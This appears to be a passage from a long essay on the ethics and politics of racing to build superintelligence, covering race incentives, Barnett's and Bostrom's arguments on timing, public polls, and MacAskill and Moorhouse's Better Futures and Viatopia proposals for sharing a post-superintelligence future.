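
Even if most leaders promise something less than a cosmic utopia, the TESCREAL critics could still be right that such ideas drive the industry. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) studies how visions of AI shape policy by comparing Andreessen's manifesto, a 2025 statement by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the 2022 research philosophy of DAIR, the institute Gebru founded. For each text, it examines what future is described, who wins and loses in that future, what part technology plays in history, and how much power people still have to change course.

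Andreessen wants growth without limit, perhaps reaching other stars, while MIRI cares first about survival. DAIR wants communities that technology has harmed to help design it, and to be free to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three nonetheless treat the future as practically settled unless people adopt one particular remedy. The remedy is a global off switch for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen, and a transfer of power to marginalised people for DAIR. They find the same habit in government policy, such as a 2025 order by President Trump that treats AI as a race America must win. They would rather have regulators watch what AI systems actually do and keep adjusting the rules in response.

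Their complaint is fairer to some of these writers than to others. MIRI's warning is conditional, like a doctor's warning that a patient will die without an operation, so it is not fatalistic. Oldenburg and Papyshev also chose one manifesto for each camp, and people seldom admit doubts in a manifesto. None of the three texts comes from a company that builds the most powerful systems. They acknowledge that the study does not try to explain how such ideas reach policymakers, so it is better evidence about rhetoric than about what drives the industry's decisions.

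Money is clearly a motive too. When Meta reorganised its AI work around superintelligence in August 2025, Fortune (2025) cited analysts who said investors saw such models as a way to make products more engaging and sell more advertising. A year later, CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* put the company's 2026 capital budget at $145 billion, largely for data centres. Investors who fund spending on that scale expect a financial return. *xAI Blasts Off*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Musk's merged firm was valued at $1.25 trillion and that SpaceX aimed to raise roughly $50 billion by selling shares to the public. The idea of a sentient sun may help sell those shares, but Musk wanted to settle Mars long before he had an AI company to finance.

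Zuckerberg says he cannot understand why anyone who expects AI to destroy most jobs, and much of humanity's relevance, would rush to build it. Rivalry explains this quite well. Suppose a company thinks that superintelligence has a chance r of causing a disaster, whoever builds it, and that if it holds back, a rival will build it anyway with probability q. By holding back, the company reduces the danger by only

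r(1 − q).

If r is 10% and q is 95%, the company would give up a fortune to lower the risk by half a percentage point. Its directors may even persuade themselves that the world is better off if they get there first, since they at least are worried. Every other company can reason the same way, which is why q is so high.

Governments reason like this as well. Zuckerberg warns that slowing down American AI would help China. The belief that superintelligence is inevitable makes matters worse, since it amounts to setting q at 100%. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses the industry's "prophets" of spreading that belief and of claiming that only they can keep us safe. A year later, Meta's chief AI officer agreed with half of this. An enforceable agreement would lower q for everyone at once, which no company can do alone.

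Developers who join the AI race out of hope, greed or fear can behave in much the same way. Early believers in the cosmic vision may have started the race, but we hardly need them to explain its present speed. Musk is the most likely exception, because he seems to want the money at least partly to fund space settlement.

### A case for speed without the stars

Rapid AI development can be defended without a cosmic aim. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that hopes to automate work, defends it for the sake of people alive now. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) starts from how badly we predict the future. Experts cannot agree on what a housing policy will do over twenty years, so he does not believe anyone who claims to know what a delay in AI will do over billions of years. He adds that we would laugh at a government that entered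 a catastrophic war because it had calculated a benefit a billion years later.

Barnett then disputes Bostrom's argument that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs any gain from speed. An asteroid that killed us might leave the Earth lifeless for good, he says, but an AI that killed us would still exist and could build its own civilisation and settle the stars. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. He argues that it would be a disaster for eight billion people but not an astronomical one, so we should weigh it against the billions whom AI might save. He sees the danger and the benefit as inseparable, because a machine capable of killing everyone could also cure ageing.

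Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would refuse a ten-year delay for a single point, since nearly a billion people would die while they waited. That figure is too high. At 150,000 deaths a day from all causes, about 550 million people die in a decade. His conclusion still holds, because lowering the risk by one point would save only 80 million of eight billion people in expectation. On these assumptions, a year of delay means 55 million deaths that AI would have prevented, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.7 points. If AI would save only a tenth of the people who die in a year, a reduction of less than a tenth of a point would be enough.

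The case for delaying AI then depends on how much safer a delay would make it, and Barnett thinks the gain would be very small. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and he thinks AI models have improved in the same way. In the discussion below the essay, the commenter titotal replied that learning from experience is an argument for gradual progress, since people find it harder to adapt when everything changes at once. Another commenter, Guy Raveh, suggested speeding up scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down the general systems that cause most of the worry. Barnett answered that the general systems are the useful ones. He argued that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners also needed whole industries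 that did not yet exist, including one for liquid helium.

Barnett's point about medicine is good, but his history leaves out accidents that nobody would survive to learn from. He says he knows of no precedent in which a general rule of caution before momentous changes proved right. A smaller case is thalidomide, which the American drug regulator Frances Kelsey refused to approve in 1960 until its maker supplied better evidence. Thousands of babies in other countries were born with severe malformations, but very few in the United States were. Barnett could fairly answer that Kelsey needed the power to forbid the drug, and that he worries about regulators with such power.

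Barnett's argument about replacement is also too hasty. By Bostrom's definition, our replacement by another civilisation can still be an existential catastrophe if most of what made the future worth having is lost. Barnett thinks it is a mistake to assume that only biological minds can be conscious. He may be right, but conscious machines could still be miserable, or use the energy of the stars for something worthless. His fallback claim is that nobody can show that delay would change this permanently. Longtermists should provide some evidence that it would, and this is the strongest part of his case.

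Bostrom himself has worked out the argument for people now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Left to ourselves, we have on average about 40 years to live. If superintelligence removed ageing and kept everyone as safe as a healthy young adult, we might expect something like 1,400 years. Building it would then lengthen the average life so long as the chance p that it kills us all satisfied

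(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which means p < 97%.

This compares building superintelligence with never building it, and hardly anyone has to make that choice today. We can also build it later. Let m be a person's chance of dying in the coming year, and let Δ be the amount by which a year of safety work would lower p. For someone who wants the longest expected life, waiting is worthwhile if, roughly,

Δ > m(1 − p).

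If the risk of AI catastrophe (p) is 10% and the annual risk of death (m), averaged over the world's population, is about 0.7%, waiting a year is worthwhile if the year's work cuts the AI risk by more than about 0.6 of a percentage point. In Bostrom's own models, the best course is often to move quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before full use, presumably because safety work is most useful when there is a system to work on. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. This does not contradict *Astronomical Waste*, since he is now counting only existing people.

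People alive today have conflicting interests that the averages don't show. A healthy twenty-year-old has perhaps one chance in a thousand of dying this year, so she should wait a year for any safety gain above a tenth of a percentage point. An eighty-year-old man has about one chance in twenty, so he should wait only for a gain of nearly five points or more. Both positions are reasonable. Leaving out future generations makes the arithmetic easier but does not settle who may choose the date.

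### Polls, petitions and permission

Polls are the most direct evidence of what people want, and they are not encouraging for the developers. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI, surveyed 5,410 American adults, and over the following weeks it put the same questions to 1,013 AI experts. Only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 56% of the experts. The two groups agreed much more about the companies, with 59% of the public and 55% of the experts having little or no confidence in them to develop and use AI responsibly.

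Two other polls were more directly about superintelligence, both for groups that campaign against it. YouGov surveyed about 2,300 British adults for ControlAI in January 2025, and 60% favoured a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

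With a random sample of 2,000, the 64% has a margin of error of about two points, but the question's wording could shift it by far more. Very few people would say they want a dangerous machine before it has been shown to be safe. The 64% also combines people who never want superintelligence with people who would welcome it once it was safe, a group that could include Bostrom. "Smarter-than-human" is vague too, since calculators are already better than people at long division. Still, only very bad wording could turn broad support into 5%.

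On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute also published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist. People who agree on little else evidently agree on this, much as Popper expected people to agree more easily on an evil than on an ideal. But signatories choose themselves, so even a very long list of them would not show what share of the public agrees. The statement also does not define strong buy-in, so it is unclear whether the support of 55% of Americans would be enough, or whether people in other countries, such as India and Nigeria,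 would have to be asked too.

Polls can show that people have not agreed to something, so 17% and 5% are good reasons to doubt an executive who says that he is building what humanity wants. But even a large majority would not give him permission to build it. If two-thirds of the patients in a hospital favoured an operation, a surgeon still could not perform it on the other third. Superintelligence is a harder case than surgery because one decision covers everybody. If the companies go ahead, they impose a risk on people who refused it, while a ban makes people with incurable diseases wait for treatments they would gladly have risked a good deal to get. The interests of both groups count, whether or not either is a majority.

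We normally leave decisions of this kind to legislatures, which have to hear objections, specify what they are forbidding and face the voters afterwards. Giella reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari supports a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and called for a pause in advanced AI development after Wang's warning. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* adds that Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the warning by citing Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. A vote in Congress would have an authority that no poll or petition has, but Congress answers to about 4% of the world's people. The citizens' assemblies that Cremer and Kemp recommend would have the same problem unless they drew their members from around the world.

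These polls asked about safety, regulation and the effects of AI over a few decades. Wanting safe AI that can cure cancer does not imply agreeing to a sentient sun or a world where posthumans outnumber humans. Even if people told a pollster that they supported such a future, their answers would only reflect their views that year. If they came to regret sending a ship to another star, they could not call it back the way voters can repeal a tax at the next election.

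## Longtermist replies of 2025: a harder target and a shared future

Most people who answered those polls wanted AI to be safe before anything else. In August 2025 MacAskill argued in *Better Futures*, an essay series for the research organisation Forethought, that safety alone would get us only a small part of what we could have. He wrote two of the essays with his colleague Fin Moorhouse. They agree with the critics that nobody knows what the best society would be, and they look for ways in which people who want different futures could share the universe. But they also think that most of the futures people would be happy with fall far short of the best, which a utopian could take as a new reason to overrule everyone else.

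### Surviving and flourishing

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats the expected value of the future as a product:

V = S × F.

S is the probability that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe, and F is how good we should expect the future to be if it does. On this scale, extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future, which humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well, has a value of 1.

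The views of MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, are close to an S of more than 0.8 and an F of less than 0.1. Taking 0.8 and 0.1 as the starting point, we can compare some improvements:

| | S | F | Value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | |
| Perfect survival | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Better flourishing | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Perfect flourishing | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

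Raising F from 0.1 to just 0.125 would do as much good as removing every risk to our survival. Raising it to 0.3 would do eight times as much good, and raising it to 1 would do 36 times as much.

These figures leave out how hard each improvement would be. MacAskill thinks flourishing is probably harder to influence, and calls this the strongest argument against his view. He therefore claims only that work on flourishing is about as important as work on survival.

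The comparison also depends heavily on F, which is a guess. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put it below 1%. He raised it to around 10% because of the arguments in the new essays, then settled on 5 to 10% after more thought. If we would do fairly well by default, with F at 0.7, perfect survival would add 0.14 and perfect flourishing would add 0.24. With numbers that close, the easier task should probably come first.

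The claim that F is low is stranger than it looks. By definition, a future with a value of 0.1 is exactly as good as a lottery with a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Few people would consider a peaceful and prosperous world equivalent to that lottery, so MacAskill needs an argument that such a world could still lack nearly all of the value it could have had.

### Why one mistake could cost so much

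In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call a future "mostly great" if its value is at least 0.5, and near-best if it is at least 0.9. They test these standards on what they call common-sense utopia, a world most of us would accept at once. In it, a hundred billion people live on a restored Earth, or elsewhere if they prefer. They are all very happy and may do almost anything that harms no one else. There is no war, and hardly any animal or machine suffers.

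Moorhouse and MacAskill think a rich future society could still contain a serious moral mistake that nobody living there would notice. Even the victims of past injustices sometimes did not see them as wrong, and our society keeps tens of billions of animals in misery. Getting richer did not stop us, so we cannot assume that more wealth will fix future moral mistakes.

Digital minds are one of their examples. If people own conscious software the way they now own spreadsheet programs, they may create vast numbers of beings whose lives are much worse than those lives could be. But if people give every such mind a vote, digital minds may soon outnumber human voters and control most of society, which would be a disaster on the view that human values have special importance.

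Disagreements about well-being could cause similar trouble. Today, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who also values knowledge and friendship can agree to build a hospital. A civilisation that could design new minds would have to choose between their views. It could fill its planets with machines that feel constant bliss and do nothing else, or with people who learn, struggle and fall in love, and each side would think the other's choice wasted almost all the value the future could have.

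Even the question of how to divide space has no safe answer. If the first to arrive may keep what they find, a few people could end up owning nearly all of it. Equal shares would give many galaxies to people who have no use for them or would use them cruelly. Some environmentalists would want us to leave most of the stars alone, while a total utilitarian would see an empty galaxy as an enormous loss.

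These examples show that almost any choice would be a catastrophe according to somebody's moral view, not that it would in fact be one. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they are not assuming any particular answers. Here longtermists are themselves making the plurality objection, that anyone who picks a single future is very likely to get it wrong.

### Multiplying, adding and setting a limit

To explain how one flaw could do so much damage, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future might be a product of several factors. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on happiness, freedom, variety, the treatment of digital minds and the use of space. A future that scores 0.9 on four of these and 0.1 on the other has an average score of 0.74, but its value is only

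0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.07.

In *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the essays, MacAskill (2025) gives the results for five scores chosen at random. The average future has a value of about 0.03, and only one in a thousand reaches 0.48. If we treat 0.48 as the value of the best feasible future, only 1.5% of futures achieve at least half that value and so count as mostly great.

If the factors instead add together, a future's value is its average score, so the one with a single bad flaw is worth 0.74. With five random scores, about 69% of futures would have at least half the value of the best one in a thousand.

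Multiplying the factors fits some cases well. Someone with good friends, plenty of money and severe depression may have a life much closer to an ordinary one than to the best. But a city with wonderful music and dull architecture has lost only the pleasure of good buildings. The number of factors is also arbitrary, and the average value would be a quarter with two factors and about a thousandth with ten. A product of positive numbers also cannot fall below zero, though a future full of suffering could be worse than extinction. The model makes the idea of a narrow target easy to understand, but it is not evidence that the target is narrow.

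Moorhouse and MacAskill also make an argument that does not depend on the model. On a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, two equally good galaxies are worth twice as much as one. We might eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. They think filling the rest with happy people would not be enough either, because the best use of matter and energy is probably far better than almost any other. People would have to find that use and copy it as often as they could. It might be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had used the endless repetition of a single best experience as an example of a ruined future.

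We can avoid this conclusion by saying that value has an upper limit. For example, let g be the number of star systems that people have filled with good lives, and let the value of the future be

g / (g + 1).

One good star system is then worth 0.5 and nine are worth 0.9, so common-sense utopia around a single star is already mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this argument works only under special conditions. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total. Any smooth curve is almost straight over such a small change, so the view becomes linear in practice. For the argument to work, the limit therefore has to apply to what humanity itself adds.

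We also have to decide how to count bad things. Suppose people settle all 10²² stars within reach, and the inhabitants of one star system live in torment. If we apply the same limit to goods and bads separately, and then subtract, the value is about

1 − 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5,

so one star system has cancelled half the value of all the rest. If we subtract the bad lives from the good ones before applying the limit, that star system hardly matters. But then a million galaxies of torment and a million galaxies of joy cancel out, and adding a single happy star system raises the value of the whole from 0 to 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible. Since it is the only kind of view they examine that makes a near-best future easy to reach, they conclude that the target is probably narrow.

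This conclusion assumes that all futures can be ranked on one scale. That assumption excludes views such as Berlin's, on which some futures are neither better nor worse than others, nor equally good. MacAskill admits that it is a substantial assumption.

### Why people may never agree

People sometimes hit a narrow target by aiming at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers build aeroplanes every day. But in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that humanity is unlikely to agree on what is best and then act on it, even with help from superintelligent advisers.

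They argue that much of our present agreement is about things such as health and money, which are useful for almost any purpose, and that this agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of both. We have also done very little moral thinking so far, and our views may diverge as we do more, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

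The moral progress of recent centuries is less reassuring than it seems. We judge the past by modern values, so any change towards those values looks like progress to us. Many past wrongs also ended partly because their victims protested and went on strike. Chickens and people who do not exist yet cannot do that, and neither can software designed never to complain.

Superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes of fact and reasoning, but people might not want to follow their advice. Forethought compares giving such advice to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. Objective moral truths, if they exist, may seem so alien that they leave most people unmoved. If they don't exist, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. A machine computing humanity's coherent extrapolated volition might then find very little agreement about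 the far future.

Some readers of the essay's drafts were more hopeful and thought that, under the right conditions, even a world dictator would probably work out what was good and bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill's arguments count against this view, and so against one excuse for giving a single person that much power.

### Paretotopia and the price of generosity

In a 2018 talk on what he called Paretotopia, K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, described how people who cannot agree may still be able to share. The name refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Drexler argued that advanced AI could increase the world's resources so much that almost everyone could gain enormously, and that groups who understood this would have less reason to fight over shares.

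Suppose that two groups each own 50 units of resources, and that every tenfold increase in what a group owns adds one point to its satisfaction (the base-10 logarithm). AI then increases the total from 100 units to 100 million:

| What one group owns | Units | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's resources | 50 | 1.7 |
| All of today's resources | 100 | 2.0 |
| Half of the future's resources | 50 million | 7.7 |
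| All of the future's resources | 100 million | 8.0 |

Each group gains 6 points if they share the growth equally. By seizing everything, a group would gain only another 0.3. Suppose it were sure to win the struggle, but the struggle had a probability p of destroying the growth and leaving the group with its original 50 units. Fighting would make sense only if

8(1 − p) + 1.7p > 7.7, which means p is below about 5%.

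The first two groups would lose even less satisfaction by compromising with a small third group. If they gave it a thousandth of the total, each would lose less than a thousandth of a point. The third group would have 100,000 units and a satisfaction of 5, far more than either of the others has today.

Drexler's argument depends on diminishing returns. If a group's satisfaction were proportional to its resources, taking everything would double its satisfaction, and fighting would be worthwhile at any p below about 50%. A group that mainly wants to be richer than its neighbour would gain nothing from equally shared growth. The argument is therefore reassuring about people who want comfort and security, but much less so about people who want to fill the universe with something or to come first.

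### Trading on moral grounds

Ord used the term "moral trade" in 2015 for exchanges that people make because each thinks the result is morally better. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob hates litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering, even if they disagree about which matters more.

Forethought imagines a much larger trade. Most people might want common-sense utopia, while a minority might be total utilitarians. As Bostrom suggested earlier, the majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have the other 20 billion galaxies. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted. People who care about digital minds could also compensate those who don't for treating these minds well, which might take few resources. Some groups could use the same resources for different goals. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could together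 create minds that have both.

Other pairs would find it harder to agree. In April 2026 a forum exchange, the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, contrasted people who think a great future must have recognisably human values with people who hope for a "worthy successor" very different from us. The two groups might divide up space if the first only wanted human life to continue somewhere. But a reserve for humans would not satisfy someone who thinks a galaxy controlled by machines is a tragedy wherever it is. Bader found the same problem in Nozick's framework.

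There is also a case for bargaining early. People who are still fairly poor by cosmic standards may gladly give up distant galaxies for health and comfort now. Once they are immensely rich, they may want the galaxies as well. MacAskill also notes that nobody yet knows what they would want after long reflection, so they might accept fair rules now that they would reject later. But an early bargain would bind people who did not know what they were giving up, as well as their descendants, who never took part.

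### Threats, linear values and concentrated power

Trade does much less for people whose values are linear and very specific. If Annie and Bob worship different gods and each wants as many temples as possible, no building will serve them both. Annie would have more to gain from a deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. If all the powerful groups want to use every available galaxy in their own way, each will end up with roughly the share it started with. If one of them has the correct moral view and controls 1% of the resources, the future will have only about 1% of its possible value, even if the groups divide the resources peacefully.

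Altruists might get most of the distant galaxies if few other people wanted them, but Forethought warns that great wealth could give selfish people similar ambitions. A rich man might want two thousand blissful copies of himself twice as much as one thousand, or collect galaxies as a hobby. The giving of today's billionaires is not encouraging. They give away roughly $50 billion a year, about 6% of the $800 billion that their wealth of about $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return.

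Threats could do even more damage. If Alice knows that Bob cares about animals, she can threaten to torture them unless he hands over some of his resources. Whether he gives in or not, he would have been better off by his own standards if he had never met her. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out such threats, and the other 99% as well as possible. If a bad use of resources counts only as much as a good one, the value of the future is

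0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

If it counts a hundred times as much, the value is

0.99 − 100 × 0.01 = −0.01,

which is worse than extinction. Laws against blackmail might help, but the authors are not sure that groups with very different values could agree on what counts as a threat. By their reckoning, preventing threats would make a mostly great future likely on the views that set an upper limit on what humanity can add, but not on linear ones.

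Concentrated power would prevent many trades. Suppose one person in a thousand holds a certain view. In a random group of ten rulers, the chance that at least one holds it is about 1%. Among 5,000 people with a share of power, it is over 99%. Majority rule wouldn't fully solve this, because a majority may ban something it cares little about but a minority values enormously.

Trade also starts from what each party already owns. A farmer in Malawi who cares deeply about humanity's future has almost nothing to offer the owner of a rocket company, and may have to accept whatever the owner decides. Forethought acknowledges that the outcome depends on the distribution of power and on what happens if nobody agrees. A fair bargain would therefore need a fair starting point, which trade cannot provide.

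### Carlsmith on living with other values

In *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, a 2024 essay series, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a warmer way to share the future than bargaining. He begins with the common argument that a superintelligence with slightly wrong values might pursue them so thoroughly that it would leave nothing we care about. But people's values also differ from one another. If a small difference is enough to ruin the future, each of us has a similar reason to fear anyone else who might gain that much power, and perhaps to seize it first.

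Carlsmith wants us to notice where this reasoning leads before we follow it. He points out that ordinary morality includes more than ranking outcomes. We also try to be kind to people who want different things, respect their boundaries and find ways to live alongside them. He thinks some of this should extend to AIs, which might matter morally, and that we should not think of them only as tools or enemies. He also knows that gentleness can be dangerous. One of his examples is Timothy Treadwell, who was killed by a bear after living among wild bears he loved in Alaska.

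His essays fill a gap in the case for trade. A group strong enough to take everything no longer needs to bargain, but it could still have good reasons to leave its neighbours alone. If a neighbour wants to cover his land with paperclips and harms nobody, we can think his project pointless and still respect his right to pursue it. But tolerance leaves open how many galaxies he should get, and it cannot require us to stand by if he creates minds on his own land in order to torture them.

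### Does the imposition come back?

MacAskill denies wanting to impose anything. He says we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one vision today would be "a great mistake". As in his earlier book, he rejects the idea that good ends justify any means. If the target is narrow, people should hope for a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction rather than a guarantee of many wonderful but lesser futures. But he distinguishes hoping for a gamble from choosing it, because it may be very wrong to take such risks with other people's lives.

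This position is consistent, but the prohibition does not follow from the ranking, and the essays include little about it. MacAskill leaves open whether a great future must also come about through a just or legitimate process. He and Moorhouse set aside the possibility of people with the correct values winning by force, because they see no reason why those people would be more likely to win. That is a good reason for most of us not to try it, but it does not explain why it would be wrong for a group that already expected to win.

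The ranking could make a practical difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options:

| | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Their assessment depends on how they combine different moral theories. One method makes the ambitious option far worse than extinction, while another makes it much more attractive than the cautious one. They draw no firm conclusion. Almost anyone alive today would choose the cautious option, but an official or executive who used the second method might choose the ambitious one on their behalf.

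Forethought does consider whether a narrow target is a reason to seek power for oneself. It imagines someone with a billionth of the world's power who manages to increase it a hundredfold. If people's values never converge, the future would improve by only about a millionth of its possible value, as judged by that person. If values do converge, an ordinary person could probably do more good by helping humanity to survive or flourish. This should persuade most of us, but it is much less reassuring about the head of a leading AI company. If values never converge and he could raise his share of power from 0.1% to 10%, the future would improve by nearly a tenth of its possible value, as judged by him. Forethought allows for this exception and mentions other arguments against seeking power, but critics most fear the people the exception covers.

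Nozick distrusted contentment that a world's founders had designed into its inhabitants. Moorhouse and MacAskill go further and think that even free and happy people could be living in a moral catastrophe without knowing it. The history of slavery suggests they may be right. But if contentment is no evidence that a society is good, its people will find it hard to answer a reformer who is sure he has found a hidden flaw. He should at least have to persuade them before he changes anything, as the opponents of slavery had to persuade voters and lawmakers.

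Some versions of the target would also require a great deal of control. If one star system of torment can cancel half the value of a civilisation that spans 10²² stars, somebody has to make sure that no such system ever exists. That would take the kind of authority Stocker feared a long reflection would need. Someone who cared most about eliminating the last traces of suffering might accept that authority, but someone who cared more about freedom would see it as a catastrophe.

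The best answer to the charge of imposition is that ordinary people want very little by cosmic standards. A total utilitarian would lose so little by leaving them the Milky Way that he would have almost no reason to interfere with a common-sense utopia there. Forethought recommends giving a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, which people could accept without agreeing on what should happen in the rest of the universe.

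But people could divide the galaxies only after superintelligence had made it possible to reach them. They can trade their shares of the galaxies but not their exposure to the danger of building superintelligence, so they would still need some way to decide together how much of that danger to accept.

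## Viatopia: aiming for a good stopping place, 2026

MacAskill's *Viatopia*, published by Forethought in January 2026, is based on the idea that people who cannot agree on where humanity should end up may still agree on where it should go next. He begins by complaining that many of the world's biggest companies are racing to build superintelligence, while almost nobody has described a good society for after they succeed. He does not claim to have a description either. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, he said that he was a moral philosopher and had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like.

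MacAskill therefore looks for a good stopping place on the way. Viatopia, which he translates as "by way of this place", is a halfway stage in which society is on track to reach a near-best future, even if nobody there yet knows what that future would be like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do in life still has good reason to get an education, and walkers lost in the wilderness should climb to where they can see the land. The long reflection is one possible viatopia, but MacAskill no longer assumes that the stop must be long, because superintelligent advisers might do the thinking quickly.

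### What counts as being on track

MacAskill defines viatopia more exactly in the notes to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* A viatopia is any society whose expected value is at least 0.5, where a guaranteed best feasible outcome is worth 1. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go from here, so only one in ten thousand would be better. The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

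MacAskill estimates that our present society is at about 0.08, far short of viatopia. By that estimate, reaching viatopia would make the future more than six times as valuable in expectation.

The threshold has an odd consequence. Suppose that common-sense utopia is worth only 0.1, and compare two societies:

| Prospects | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to become common-sense utopia | 0.10 | No |
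| 60% chance of a near-best future (0.9), 40% chance of extinction | 0.54 | Yes |

Hardly anyone would call the second society a good place to stop. MacAskill wouldn't either, since he also wants a viatopia to have very little risk of catastrophe, but he lists that requirement separately from the definition. For people who doubt that anyone can measure value on such a scale, he suggests defining viatopia instead as a state with a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. That definition rules out the gamble, and it might have been the better one to use for everyone.

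He also defines an outcome as the whole history of a society, including how it came about. So someone who thinks a near-best future must have fair origins can deny that a benevolent dictator's world is near-best, however pleasant it is to live in.

### Neither a blueprint nor a list of repairs

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism and protopianism. Utopians decide what the ideal society is and head for it. He thinks they have a bad record even if we set aside the atrocities, because writers since Plato have described perfect societies that look dreadful to later readers. Each generation was confident, but its descendants found its mistakes obvious, and we should expect our descendants to find our mistakes obvious too.

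The futurist Kevin Kelly uses the word "protopianism" for much the same approach as Popper's piecemeal engineering. MacAskill compares it to always stepping uphill, which takes a walker to the top of the nearest hill and leaves them there, even if a mountain stands across the valley. Popper would have answered that leaders who force people through hardship for the sake of a better society have seldom shown them first that such a society is possible.

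Superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and MacAskill's main worry is that people who take them one by one may prioritize quick gains at the expense of the long run. This is a little unfair, because a protopian can rank problems too. An emergency doctor needs no theory of perfect health to treat a heart attack before a broken wrist. But she can do so because the patients are in front of her, and her method works less well for problems that have not hurt anybody yet.

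One reader of the essay asked when the two approaches would recommend different actions, since protopians also want wealth, science and safety. Space law is one example. The lack of rules about who may send ships to other stars harms nobody today, so a protopian might ignore it until a ship was ready to leave, while a viatopian would want the rules well before then.

### Goods for any society

MacAskill borrows an idea from John Rawls, the American political philosopher. Rawls's "primary goods" are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and money. MacAskill suggests that there are also societal primary goods, which would help a society whatever future its people were aiming at:

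- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other contests that leave people worse off
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

A society could have all of these and still end up somewhere terrible, so MacAskill adds five conditions that would help it steer. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible. Its people should be able and willing to reflect on their values. Public debate should let better arguments win over time, and decision-making should help people achieve what they value as fully as possible. Finally, these arrangements should be hard to overturn. He calls the list provisional.

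He promised more concrete essays. Forethought's *William MacAskill*, a list of his work up to April 2026, includes no direct sequel, but he covered some of the ground in other pieces and in a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He does not match his proposals to the five conditions, but they fit fairly well:

| Condition | A more concrete version |
|---|---|
| Keep many futures possible | No settlement of other star systems before 2100 |
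| Help people reflect | AI advisers that help users examine their values instead of flattering them |
| Let better arguments win | Power spread widely enough that leaders still meet people who disagree |
| Help people achieve what they value | Binding agreements to fund things that everyone cares about a little |
| Keep the arrangements stable | A superintelligence project run by several democracies |

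The agreements need some explanation. Suppose that a million people each care mostly about themselves but would also like to see less poverty. Left alone, each spends his spare dollar on himself. If a law makes everyone give a dollar, each person loses one dollar and sees a million dollars go to the poor. Let c be the value he puts on a dollar for the poor, compared with a dollar for himself. He should vote for the law if

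1,000,000 × c > 1,

so he need only care a millionth as much. But he would be better off still if everyone else paid and he did not. MacAskill doubts that superintelligence would solve this problem. Someone who saw the agreement coming might even alter his own mind so that he no longer cared about the poor and had no reason to join. The agreement would then need a government that could compel him.

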